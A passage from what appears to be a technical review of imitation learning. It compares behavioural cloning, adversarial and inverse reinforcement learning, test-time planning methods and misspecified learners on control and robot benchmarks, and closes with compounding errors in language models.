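Cloning has to guess that action. Half of the runs start in B, and the guess is wrong in half of those, so cloning loses the full return of 2 in a quarter of all runs, an expected loss of 0.5.

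For the adversarial method, let β be the probability of taking the right action in B on the first step. The mismatch on that step is 1 whatever β is, because the demonstrations contain no visits to B at that point. On the second step, the learner is in the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β), and in A and B with probability 0.25(1 + β) each. The demonstrations have frequencies of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for the bad state. The total mismatch over both steps is

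1 + 2 × |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β) = 2 − β

This is smallest at β = 1. The method thus finds the right action in an unlabelled state, because the wrong action leads to a state the expert never visits.

The same reasoning applies to longer episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that the best match takes the expert's action in every good state, seen or unseen, on all steps except possibly the last. The last step is an exception because an error there would not show up in any later step. The expected gap is therefore at most about 1 for any horizon. In a simulated problem with 20 states, one demonstration and H = 1,000, cloning lost 998.9 and the adversarial method lost 0.7.

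Rajaraman and colleagues proved the H² growth unavoidable in a variant of CLIFF that belongs to this class. Their result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues because their learner could practise for only as many episodes as it had demonstrations, whereas Xu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the dynamics. In practice, this means having enough rollouts to estimate its occupancy accurately.

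Permanent mistakes ruin DAgger's guarantee, but they help here because they make the largest possible difference to the occupancy and so are the easiest to detect. But the learner must then be able to stop making them. Swamy and colleagues show that in problems without recovery, a learner that keeps taking wrong actions at a fixed rate κ can still lose on the order of κH², however it was trained. They conclude that reward matching is no "silver bullet" for such problems.

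Xu and colleagues also describe a class of problems where adversarial imitation does badly. Each episode stays in its starting state whatever the learner does, and the learner earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it takes the expert's action. A wrong action does not change later states, so the mistake cannot be detected from them.

Suppose there are two equally likely starting states and one step, and by chance four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. A perfect copy of the expert visits each state with frequency 0.5, so its total mismatch with the recorded frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2. A policy that takes the wrong action in the first state 20% of the time has frequencies of 0.4 and 0.5 for the right actions and 0.1 for the wrong one. Its mismatch is also 0.2, so the method does not favour the perfect copy, even though the other policy loses 0.1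 on average. Cloning would copy the expert's action in both states and lose nothing.

In the worst case, the gap on such problems is of order H√(|S|/N) for N demonstrations and |S| states, up to a maximum of order H. Xu and colleagues expect such isolated states to be rare in practice. Their favourable class is also idealised, since a real hopping robot can survive many slightly wrong actions. It explains well why matching can succeed when a mistake soon leads to a fall, but less well why matching would succeed on tasks where mistakes are subtle.

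### The tree with shaky hands

A small experiment in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) shows the value of practice more directly. It uses a branching tree with seven levels, in which only the actions along the leftmost path earn a reward. The demonstrations show an expert going straight down this path. At each state, there is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one the learner chose. One of the available actions leads back up to the previous branching point, so the learner can recover.

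Over seven steps, at least one random action occurs 79% of the time. The cloned policy could not get back to the path after leaving it, because the demonstrations contained no states off the path. Wu and Choudhury's version of maximum-entropy IRL got back to the path and achieved higher returns. Its learned reward is higher on the path than off it, so RL favors actions that lead back.

The IRL learner almost certainly trained under the same 20% noise, because Wu and Choudhury make the noise part of the environment in which their algorithm collects its practice runs. The cloned policy learned only from noise-free demonstrations, so it was the only one tested under noise that was absent from its training. Wu and Choudhury report no test with noise that was absent from the IRL learner's training.

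The experiment is therefore good evidence that practice teaches recovery from disturbances that occur during practice, but not that a policy from a learned reward withstands new ones. It also leaves open how much of the benefit requires a learned reward, because injecting noise during the demonstrations would have provided examples of climbing back up for cloning as well.

### The dispute over benchmarks

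The main experimental support for GAIL came from simulated control tasks. Ho and Ermon trained experts with RL on the true reward, then tested each imitation method on varying numbers of recorded expert demonstrations. On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with the fewest demonstrations. On Humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

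Spencer and colleagues object that most of these tasks are too easy to reveal compounding errors. With 25 demonstrations per task, they obtained the following average returns from plain cloning:

| Task | Expert | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Only Ant shows a substantial shortfall, and returns there varied widely for both the expert and the learner. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner could represent the expert on these tasks, which left other methods little room to improve on cloning. They attribute the weak cloning results in earlier work to poor optimisation and the choice of model.

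The two sets of experiments differed in network size and in when training stopped. Ho and Ermon used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, and trained the cloned policies on 70% of the data until the error on the remaining 30% stopped falling. Spencer and colleagues used layers of 512 units on the control tasks and trained for 20 million optimisation steps.

The two studies also differed in how much data each demonstration contained. Ho and Ermon's demonstrations had only about 50 state-action pairs each. A full episode on the walking tasks can last 1,000 steps, so they kept roughly one step in 20. After the validation split, a single demonstration left about 35 examples for training the cloned policy. If Spencer and colleagues' demonstrations were complete episodes of that length, 25 of them contained about 25,000 pairs.

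Thinning of this kind probably hurts cloning more than GAIL. Cloning learns only from these pairs, so each discarded pair is a lost label. GAIL's discriminator needs only a representative sample of the expert's situations, and the learner finds out how one situation leads to the next through its own practice. Because neighbouring steps are so similar, a sample spread over a whole episode is nearly as representative as the full recording. For the same reason, cloning loses less than 95% of the information even though 95% of the pairs are discarded.

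Real recordings normally include every step, so thinning makes the test artificially hard for cloning. It is unclear how much of GAIL's early advantage this explains, because neither group varied the thinning while keeping the networks and training the same. Ho and Ermon's own results suggested that the amount of data mattered. Cloning performed satisfactorily on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant once it had enough demonstrations, and on Reacher, an arm-reaching task, it needed fewer than GAIL. Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning recovered the best policy on both of their test tasks with enough data, though their reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations on HalfCheetah.

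GAIL's advantage may also come from the form of its reward. The reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so in tasks where a fall ends the episode, a policy earns more by staying upright longer, even if the discriminator is nearly useless. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* treats this kind of reward bias as a defect to correct.

Spencer and colleagues' objection is strong for the tasks they tested, but those did not include Humanoid, where Ho and Ermon reported one of the clearest gaps. The evidence suggests that adversarial imitation can work with far fewer demonstrations, but these benchmarks seldom show it preventing failures that more demonstrations would not also prevent. Spencer and colleagues suggest using tasks where the learner cannot represent the expert exactly, and comparing new methods with carefully tuned versions of cloning and DAgger.

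### What the practice costs

Combining a learned reward with reinforcement learning (RL) reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but the policy has to practise in the environment. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from the true reward did. Wu and Choudhury call it a strange inversion to solve a harder problem, RL, inside the loop of a supposedly easier one.

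In their experiments, ordinary maximum-entropy IRL took between 126 and 296 rounds of 15,000 simulated steps each, or 1.9 to 4.4 million steps in total, to reach 70% of the expert's return. At ALVINN's 25 steps per second, that would be 21 to 49 hours of driving, much of it bad. Adding the expert's recorded transitions to the data used for RL, and using the expert's next action when estimating values, reduced the number of rounds to between 7 and 115. The improvement was largest on Hopper.

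Some of the search that reward matching requires is unavoidable in the worst case. Swamy and colleagues describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million possible paths, and a learner that has to match the expert's whole path may need to search among them. A cloned policy chooses between two actions at each of 20 recorded states, which makes 40 options. Reward matching has the better bound partly because the learner has to solve this harder problem.

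Training is also unstable, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. If the simulated van drives too far to the right, the discriminator lowers the reward there. The policy may then move too far to the left, and the next discriminator penalises that instead. Swamy and colleagues note that a learner which always picks the best response to the current critic will typically keep changing its policy in this way.

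The usual remedies limit how quickly the policy changes or make it more random. Ho and Ermon limited the size of each policy update, partly because their estimates of the update's direction were noisy. Fixing the reward in advance avoids training the policy against a changing reward. SQIL, a simpler method, does this by giving every state-action pair from the expert a reward of 1 and every pair from the learner a reward of 0. Swamy and colleagues observe that this removes the guarantee on the policy's quality and makes it necessary to stop training early, before performance collapses.

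Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount of practice needed. They also pointed out that GAIL has to find out by random exploration which actions bring it closer to the expert's behaviour, whereas DAgger can query the expert. They expected that the most efficient method would eventually combine a good model of the environment with queries to the expert.

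## The view that policies from learned rewards are still brittle and need planning when deployed

Ho and Ermon argue for a learned reward on the assumption that RL will then find a policy that does well on it. Qi and colleagues argue that RL often falls short, and that the resulting policies break down under small disturbances. They propose keeping the learned reward after training and using it to plan, which means predicting the results of several possible actions in a model of the environment and taking the action with the best predicted result.

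### What the discarded reward still contains

Qi and colleagues doubt that RL finds the best possible policy for the inferred reward in practice. If it did, keeping the reward after training would be pointless, because the policy would already pick the highest-scoring action in every state. But the policy network may be too limited to represent the best behaviour, or its training may stall at a mediocre solution. GAIL makes this worse because its reward keeps changing while the policy learns.

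In experiments on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the rewards that GAIL's discriminator gave to the trained policy had a noticeably different distribution from those it gave to the expert. A similar mismatch appeared on Hopper with PWIL, an imitation method whose reward does not come from adversarial training.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because on Hopper the discriminator could still distinguish the expert from a GAIL policy whose average return was less than 2% lower (3,506 against 3,570). The argument also implies, oddly, that a planner can use GAIL's reward only because training is incomplete, since perfect training would make the reward the same everywhere.

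*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate tradition, common in off-road and road driving, in which engineers learn a reward by IRL and give it to a planner instead of discarding it. Qi and colleagues also keep the trained policy and use it to suggest actions to the planner.

### Looking ahead before each action

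Their method is called IMPLANT, short for Imitation with Planning at Test-time. It starts from a policy, a reward function r and a value function V, all trained with an ordinary IRL method. V(s) estimates how much reward the policy will collect from state s onwards, and many RL algorithms learn such a function anyway. During deployment, IMPLANT repeats four steps:

1. Sample B candidate actions from the policy in the current state.
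2. For each candidate, start a simulator in the current state, take the candidate action, and then follow the policy's average action until K steps have passed.
3. Score each simulated run with the learned reward, and add the learned value of its last state.
4. Execute the first action of the best run, observe the new state, and start again.

With γ as the discount factor, the score of a run is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴷ⁻¹ r(s₍K₋₁₎, a₍K₋₁₎) + γᴷ V(s_K)

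Suppose the van is drifting to the right and the planner simulates 50 steps ahead, which is two seconds at ALVINN's rate. Each step in the lane has a reward of 2.3, and each step on the verge has a reward of 0.36. If the van steers straight ahead, the simulated run has 30 steps in the lane and 20 on the verge, for a total of about 76 before discounting. If it steers slightly left, the run has 35 and 15, for a total of about 86, so the planner steers left. Each choice has only a small effect, but the planner makes a new one every twenty-fifth of a second.

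The policy supplies every later action in a simulated run, so the planner can improve only one action at a time. It may miss a recovery that needs several unusual actions in a row, and it cannot pick an action the policy never proposes. The planner needs good proposals. When Qi and colleagues replaced the policy with random actions and kept only the reward, the average return was 319 on Hopper, 2 on Walker2d and below zero on HalfCheetah.

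The planner relies entirely on the learned value when the planning length K is 0, and almost entirely on the learned reward when K is 100. Neither extreme worked best, which suggests that both functions contain errors. For Hopper and Walker2d, Qi and colleagues used 20 candidates of 50 steps each, or 1,000 simulated steps for each real step. For HalfCheetah, they used only two candidates of ten steps each.

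### Performance under noise

Qi and colleagues trained on four demonstrations per task, thinned as in Ho and Ermon's experiments, which left 200 state-action pairs. They averaged each result over five training runs. Without noise, IMPLANT improved on GAIL for all three simulated bodies, by 15.7% on average.

They then added noise to the motor commands, which run from −1 to 1, or to the next state. The noise was present only during testing, and the planner's simulator did not include it. Each cell of the table gives the average return of the GAIL policy alone, followed by that of IMPLANT.

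| Noise (standard deviation) | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,506 / 3,633 | 4,059 / 5,240 | 3,847 / 4,403 |
| Action, 0.1 | 2,572 / 3,209 | 3,722 / 4,317 | 3,603 / 3,666 |
| Action, 0.2 | 1,360 / 1,764 | 2,960 / 3,259 | 2,626 / 2,816 |
| Action, 0.5 | 598 / 596 | 1,134 / 1,182 | 608 / 596 |
| State, 0.002 | 2,672 / 2,844 | 4,066 / 5,080 | 3,689 / 4,202 |
| State, 0.01 | 616 / 598 | 3,506 / 4,087 | 856 / 1,293 |

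Action noise of 0.1 reduces the GAIL policy's return on Hopper by 27%, and noise of 0.2 reduces it by 61%. State noise of 0.01 reduces the return by 82% on Hopper and 78% on Walker2d, but only 14% on HalfCheetah.

Planning helped most clearly when the noise was mild. At action noise of 0.5, it made no clear difference on any of the three bodies, probably because that much noise changes the executed action more than the choice between candidates does. Even the gains at low noise are uncertain. On Hopper at 0.1, IMPLANT's lead of 637 was smaller than the reported spread for either GAIL (1,008) or IMPLANT (714).

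A policy can also score higher under noise without being more robust to it. On HalfCheetah, IMPLANT's lead over GAIL was 1,181 without noise, 595 at action noise of 0.1 and 299 at 0.2. At 0.1, IMPLANT lost 18% of its noise-free return, compared with 8% for GAIL. Planning improved the HalfCheetah policy overall, but noise removed much of the improvement. The Hopper results fit Qi and colleagues' argument better, since IMPLANT's lead grew from 127 without noise to 637 with it. But GAIL was already close to the expert on Hopper without noise, so planning had little room to improve the policy.

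### The missing comparisons

These results show that GAIL policies can be fragile. They don't show whether policies from learned rewards are more or less fragile than cloned ones, because the cloned policies performed badly from the start. Cloning scored only 127 on Hopper without noise, so noise could hardly lower its score. It scored 114 with action noise of 0.1 and 179 with noise of 0.5. Its poor performance was expected with only 200 thinned pairs to learn from, and Spencer and colleagues' cloned policy came close to its expert on Hopper with more data. A fair test of fragility would start with cloned and GAIL policies that perform equally well without noise.

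Qi and colleagues attribute the losses to compounding errors, but other causes could produce the same results. They did not run the expert under the same noise to see how much of the loss was avoidable. A simpler explanation for the difference between the bodies is that Hopper and Walker2d can fall over, which ends the episode and loses the remaining reward, whereas HalfCheetah carries on after a stumble. A single bad jolt could therefore ruin a run even if the policy's own errors never build up. Recording how far each policy strays after one jolt would help separate these causes.

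Having the learner practise under noise, as in Wu and Choudhury's tree experiment, takes less computation than planning at deployment, but Qi and colleagues did not test it. They instead tested a version of GAIL with noise added to the recorded demonstrations. It did about as well as ordinary GAIL on Hopper at low action noise, but noisy recordings do not give the learner practice at recovering from a noisy action.

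### Misleading inputs

The gains were largest in two tests that used a misleading input instead of noise. In the first, the policy received its previous action as an extra input during training, but random numbers replaced this input during testing. Successive actions are so alike that a learner can do well in training by copying the last one. In the second, a flag switched on during training whenever the body moved faster than a set speed, but stayed off during testing.

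| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action: GAIL | 579 | 1,367 | 2,052 |
| Previous action: IMPLANT | 1,717 | 3,890 | 3,891 |
| Speed flag: GAIL | 1,733 | 2,492 | 2,628 |
| Speed flag: IMPLANT | 3,642 | 5,465 | 4,527 |

With the speed flag, IMPLANT did at least as well as it had without any misleading input. This is probably largely because Qi and colleagues gave the planner only the training version of the simulator, in which the flag still works. The faulty flag can distort the candidate actions, but once a simulated run starts, it again switches on at the right speed and the policy behaves as it did in training. The planner can then identify which candidate keeps the body moving.

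This is a real advantage of planning, but the test suits planning unusually well because the physics stayed the same, which gave the planner an exact model of everything except the broken input. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 52.1% under changed conditions, comes mostly from these tests. Calculated from the reported returns, the average gain over GAIL is about 129% with misleading inputs, 17% with state noise and 10% with action noise.

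### The same reward used by a policy and by a planner

Han, Bao and colleagues tested more directly whether the policy or the reward is at fault. They recorded the position and velocity of a small radio-controlled car driving around a track, but not the driver's commands. They then used GAIL to learn a reward, a value function and a policy in simulation from this one recording. On the real car, they compared the policy with a hand-tuned planner that used the same reward and value function.

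They also tested their own method, MPAIL, which has no policy network and uses the planner from the start of training. The planner drives the simulated car, and the discriminator and value function learn from its driving.

| Over the best five laps | Average error (m) | Largest error (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| Planner with GAIL's reward and value | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
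| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The human-driven car averaged 1.0 metre per second. Replacing the policy with a planner cut the average error by a third, so the reward contained information that the policy had not used. But the largest error barely changed and the car drove more slowly. MPAIL did much better on all three measures, which suggests that planning during training helps more than adding a planner at the end. But MPAIL also used a different reward formula, so the planner may not account for all of the improvement. The GAIL policy was a weak baseline too, because it had not learned the track reliably even in simulation.

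A second experiment tested recovery from unfamiliar places. A simulated car learned from four demonstrations to drive about 14 metres to a goal, always starting within a metre of the same point. Han, Bao and colleagues then started it at random positions in a 40-metre square, facing in random directions. MPAIL reached the goal from many more places than GAIL did. Its planner searched at most three metres ahead, which was too short a distance to find the goal by search alone. The learned reward and value must therefore have guided the car usefully even far from the demonstrations.

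MPAIL had the advantage of a rough model of how cars steer. A version that learned its own model from practice still beat GAIL, though it took longer routes. Many of the cars trained by behavioural cloning or GAIL that started near the demonstrated route stayed there, often just because they had started facing the wrong way.

### Learning to search for corrections

IMPLANT needs a simulator, and for a robot that handles objects an accurate one is hard to build. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, replace it with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what follows from an action. Their method, SAILOR, works from camera images and has four learned parts:

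- a diffusion policy, trained by cloning, that proposes the next eight actions
- a world model that compresses the images into a short list of numbers and predicts how these change
- a reward model that scores how much a predicted state resembles the expert's states rather than the learner's
- a value function for what happens after the eight steps.

At each step, SAILOR tries 256 random corrections to the proposed plan and predicts the result of each in the world model. It then samples new corrections around the ones that scored best. After six rounds, or about 12,000 simulated steps, it executes the first action of the corrected plan. Unlike IMPLANT, SAILOR can change all eight actions in the plan together, so it can find recoveries that need several unusual actions in a row.

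SAILOR first runs the cloned policy alone for about a fifth of the practice budget, which produces examples of the policy's typical mistakes. It trains a world model, a reward model and a value function on a mixture of this practice data and the demonstrations. It then practises with the planner switched on and keeps retraining all three models on the results.

Every ten rounds, the method also revisits recent runs, works out what the planner would do in each state, and trains the diffusion policy to copy those actions. This step, called distillation, is a form of DAgger in which the planner replaces the human expert. The policy gradually learns recoveries that at first required a search.

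Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and fitting a tool into a slot. On every task and at every dataset size, it succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. They also gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations on three tasks, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. The diffusion policy stopped improving after about 100 and still succeeded less often than SAILOR.

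The comparison favours SAILOR less than it seems to, because SAILOR also practised in the environment and the diffusion policy did not. On the task of putting a cereal box in the right bin, SAILOR had a budget of 500,000 steps. An episode lasts at most 150 steps, so this is more than 3,300 attempts, compared with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The result shows that practice can replace a large number of demonstrations, but not how much of the gain comes from planning during deployment.

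Two other tests by Jain and colleagues give some evidence that planning helps. They trained a diffusion policy by RL on a learned reward, without a world model, and it still performed worse than SAILOR after five times as much practice. They also varied the number of corrections that SAILOR tried at each step. Success rose as the number increased to 256, so the search itself contributed. Success did not fall even at eight times that number, although a more thorough search has more chances to find actions that score well on the learned reward without doing the task.

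These tests measure whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes in the environment where it was trained, so they don't show whether SAILOR would withstand a new disturbance. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* applies a similar combination of world model, reward model and search to the driving benchmarks nuPlan and CARLA. There, planning consistently recovered from shifts that made the underlying policy fail.

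### When planning stops helping

If distillation works well enough, the policy should eventually work without the planner. MPAIL2, a successor to MPAIL that learns on real robot arms, provides evidence for this. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained it from camera images and the arm's own readings, with 10 to 15 demonstrations per task and no record of the expert's actions. MPAIL2 learned its world model, reward, value function and policy from scratch during practice.

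On a pick-and-place task, MPAIL2 reached 82% success in under 40 minutes of training. The same method without a planner reached 16%, and a diffusion policy cloned from the demonstrations reached 12%. These figures come from each method's best saved version, and MPAIL2's success rate at the end of training was 68%. Through training, MPAIL2 also learned to try again after a missed grasp. Early on, it had continued with the rest of the movement, as the cloned policy did.

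This comparison removes the planner from training as well as from deployment. To separate the two, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues took saved versions of MPAIL2 from a simulated block-pushing task and ran each of them with and without the planner. The average success rates over five training runs were:

| Training iteration | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner | 48% | 70% | 41% | 36% | 34% |
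| Policy alone | 22% | 36% | 34% | 58% | 63% |

Early in training, the planner roughly doubled the success rate. Later, the policy did better without the planner in four of the five runs. The learned reward still agreed with the true return as well as it had before, so it was not the cause. The planner averaged its sampled plans, and this average had drifted away from the best plan it had found.

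This result is some evidence against the claim that learned policies need planning when deployed. On this task, planning was most useful while the reward was still changing, and a policy trained on the planner's experience could then perform well without it. However, the results varied widely between runs, and the test used a single simulated task with no new disturbances. A planner that executed its best plan instead of an average of plans might also have kept its advantage.

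Another approach is to plan only when the policy is going wrong. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave the original policy in control and train a value function to estimate how close the policy is to finishing the task. If the estimate shows lost progress, a planner searches a learned world model for a short correction, and the policy then resumes control. They train the value function on the policy's own runs, each labelled as a success or a failure, so the method needs no inferred reward.

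One test used π₀.₅, a large robot policy that takes instructions in words, on ten simulated kitchen tasks. The policy normally succeeds 98% of the time, but moving the arm and the objects to different starting positions reduced this to 72.6%. Adding a planner raised it to 81.5%. Each of the 3,000 trials ran once with the planner and once without it from the same starting point, which shows where the planner changed the outcome. It turned 369 failures into successes, about 45% of all failures, but it also turned 102 successes into failures, about 5% of all successes.

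A planner that is always on has more chances to do this kind of damage, and average returns like those reported for IMPLANT would not reveal it. On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues also retrained the policy on its own successful runs, which raised success from 65.2% to 78.2%, close to the planner's 80.9%. Planning during deployment may therefore add little if the policy can be retrained. Planning is more valuable when the policy belongs to another company and its weights are not available.

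### Errors in the model

All of these planners rely on their model of the environment. Several of the interventions that Crosby and colleagues' planner got wrong involved a thin wine bottle. The world model predicted that grasps would succeed when they failed, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. In MPAIL2's world model, the error in the predicted reward grew from 7% of the reward's normal variation one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead. A planner searches for the highest predicted score, so it is likely to pick plans whose scores the model overestimates.

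IMPLANT's tests involved only mild model error, because its simulator had the right physics and lacked only the random noise, which averages out to zero. Ice on the road or a heavier load would make every prediction wrong in the same direction. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gives examples of such lasting changes in which an unadapted world model predicted a higher return for the plan that did worse. Updating the model's predictions during deployment corrected the ranking without changing the reward function. That reward function came from scored observations, not demonstrations, but the same problem would affect a planner using a reward inferred from demonstrations.

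One way to reduce the risk is to limit what the learned reward decides. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to look for trajectories that are safe and make progress, then picks the most human-like of them using a score learned by IRL from 1,360 hours of human driving. A mistake in the learned score can therefore make the car brake abruptly, but is less likely to cause a collision. The system drove more than 500 miles on public roads around Las Vegas, though it controlled only lane following and the distance to other traffic. The design has no RL step to turn the reward into a policy, so the system has to keep using the reward while the car is driving.

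## Can the learner represent the expert, and is the expert reliable?

Foster and colleagues proved that cloning need not compound errors, but their result requires that the learner's policy class contain the expert's policy and that the expert be worth copying. Ross and Bagnell instead assume a fixed one-step error ε, which makes most sense when the learner cannot reproduce the expert however much data it has. Much of the disagreement about cloning comes from this difference in assumptions.

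Both of Foster and colleagues' conditions often fail in practice. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that human drivers can read hand gestures at a junction that a self-driving car may miss, and that a humanoid robot cannot physically reproduce every human movement. Human demonstrators also sometimes make mistakes, as do the language models used to teach smaller ones.

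### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so that any remaining error comes from the learner's own limits.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, so both ε and the imitation gap go to zero with enough data. A policy that fails in this regime needs more demonstrations.

In the other two regimes the learner is misspecified, so ε stays above zero. The harm depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner reaches. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the learner's error rate is ε on the states the expert visits, it is at most Cε on the states the learner visits. Replacing ε with Cε in DAgger's bound of μHε gives a bound of μHCε for cloning. Spencer and colleagues call the case where C is finite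 the Goldilocks regime. In the hard regime the learner reaches states the expert never visits, so C is infinite and only the H²ε bound remains.

| Regime | Bound for cloning | Better bound | What the better bound requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: realizable | Zero with enough data | None needed | – |
| Goldilocks: misspecified, states covered | The smaller of μHCε and H²ε | μH(ε + γ) | A simulator |
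| Hard: misspecified, states not covered | H²ε | μHε | Expert labels on the learner's states |

Suppose the expert's van is near the edge of its lane in 1% of steps, and the learner's network is too crude to steer well there. The network errs in 10% of steps near the edge and never elsewhere, so ε = 0.001. When the learner drives, the van is near the edge in 20% of steps. The learner's error rate on the states it visits is therefore 0.02, and C is 20. With H = 1,000 and μ = 5, cloning could lose up to 100, whereas the H²ε bound is 1,000.

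### Reweighting the demonstrations

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts). It uses a simulator and the original demonstrations, and never goes back to the expert:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. For each demonstrated state, estimate how much more often the learner visits it than the expert does.
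3. Multiply the training loss on each demonstrated action by this ratio.
4. Add these losses to those from earlier rounds, retrain, and repeat. Keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the van example, each demonstrated step near the edge counts 20 times, and every other step counts about 0.8 times. The resulting guarantee is

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μH(ε + γ)

where γ is the error in the estimated ratios and ε is the learner's error after reweighting. The factor C has disappeared from the formula partly because it is now inside ε. If the crude network still errs 10% of the time near the edge, its reweighted error is 0.02 and the bound is still 100. ALICE helps only if the network can steer better near the edge by steering worse where it matters less.

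Spencer and colleagues also analyse a loss from an earlier algorithm, FAIL, which trains the learner to choose actions whose next states resemble the expert's. This loss does not require the demonstrations to cover the learner's states, but the learner must be able to return to expert-like states in one step. Combining the two losses gives a bound of H(ε + μγ), in which μ multiplies only γ, the error in the ratios.

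Spencer and colleagues regard expert queries as unavoidable in the hard regime. That seems too strong, because FAIL's loss and GAIL's learned reward both give the learner feedback in states the expert never visited. Both methods do, however, need the learner to be able to return from those states to ones the expert visited.

The case for ALICE is mostly theoretical. On the standard benchmarks, cloning came so close to the expert that ALICE had almost nothing to correct. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks are in the Goldilocks regime, but they do not measure C on such tasks. The ratios are also hard to estimate, and in practice extreme values are shrunk towards 1.

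### Choosing which mistakes to make

A learner that has to make some mistakes should make the ones that do the least harm. Behavioural cloning does little to teach this, because an error on an empty road adds as much to the loss as an error beside a ditch. The demonstrations show only what follows from the expert's actions, so the learner has to practise, or be told, to find out which mistakes end in the ditch.

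Espinosa-Dice and colleagues ask how much practice this takes. In principle, the number of demonstrations is not the main obstacle. Their algorithm, STILE, compares every pair of policies in the class and picks the one whose state-action frequencies best match the demonstrations. The chosen policy's loss grows only linearly with the horizon. But STILE requires known dynamics, and comparing every pair is impossible for neural networks.

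The amount of practice the learner needs is a more serious problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a theorem by Jia and colleagues to show that, for some tasks and classes of K policies, any algorithm needs on the order of K trials or expert queries to find a good policy, and K can be as large as 2ᴴ. An efficient method therefore has to assume something about the task.

Their own method, GUITAR, is a form of IRL that replaces a search of the whole environment with a local one. It starts practice runs from states in the demonstrations and works backwards from the last step, so the learner improves one decision at a time with the later decisions already in place. With unlimited demonstrations, the guarantee is

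J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Hε_Π + H²ε_RL + H√(log K_r / n)

where ε_RL is the error of the RL step, K_r is the number of candidate rewards, and n is the number of times the method updates the reward. More practice can shrink the last two terms.

The first term is the loss due to misspecification. For a given policy in the class and a given candidate reward, the shortfall is the largest improvement that changing one action could bring on the expert's states, minus the largest improvement that some policy in the class could bring on those states. ε_Π is the largest shortfall over all such policies and rewards. It can be zero even if no policy in the class copies the expert, because a different action may be just as good.

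If ε_Π stays constant as tasks get longer, the loss from misspecification is proportional to H and errors do not compound. But ε_Π can be as large as H, and the loss would then grow as H² again. The theorem therefore gives a condition under which local search works, but each task must still be checked against it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that ε_Π does not capture whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes, and the difficulty of recovering is what makes CLIFF so hard.

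Starting from the expert's states can also waste practice on states the learner can't reach. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. GUITAR can therefore add starting states from other data, such as recordings of a less skilled robot with the same body as the learner.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it. IRL failed whether it started from the expert's states or from the normal starting point. However, GUITAR's extra states came from the best policy available to the learner, which is normally what one is trying to find. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of starting states matters a great deal, but gives less evidence about how to find good ones. In other tests, where the learner's limbs differed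 in length from the expert's, GUITAR learned faster than ordinary IRL, and cloning did poorly.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives another reason for interaction. Its algorithm, OVI, needs to represent only the expert's value function, but it relies on querying the expert. Without queries, any offline method limited to the same representation needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class, and some popular value-based methods can fail even with unlimited demonstrations.

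### Language models that are too small for their teachers

A language model trains on text that people or other models wrote, but when it generates text it continues from its own earlier tokens. Small errors can therefore build up, and long outputs get worse. Researchers call this exposure bias or error amplification, and some, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that it is a fundamental limit of these models.

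*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces compounding errors to misspecification, where the model class does not contain the expert. It proves that training with the log loss can then pick a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about H times that of the best model in the class, where H is the horizon, even with more data.

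Suppose, for example, that 1% of prompts call for an unusual style and that training can produce only one of two models.

- Model A handles the other 99% of prompts perfectly. On the unusual ones, it gives every correct token a tenth of the probability it should have.
- Model B handles the unusual prompts perfectly. On all the others, it gets one crucial token wrong half the time.

Model A is better because it fails on about 1% of prompts, while B fails on about half. Model A's average extra log loss is 0.01 × H × log 10, or 0.023H, where H is the answer's length in tokens, because the penalty applies to every token of an unusual answer. Model B's is 0.99 × log 2, or 0.69, at any length. Minimising log loss therefore favours A for answers shorter than about 30 tokens and B for longer ones.

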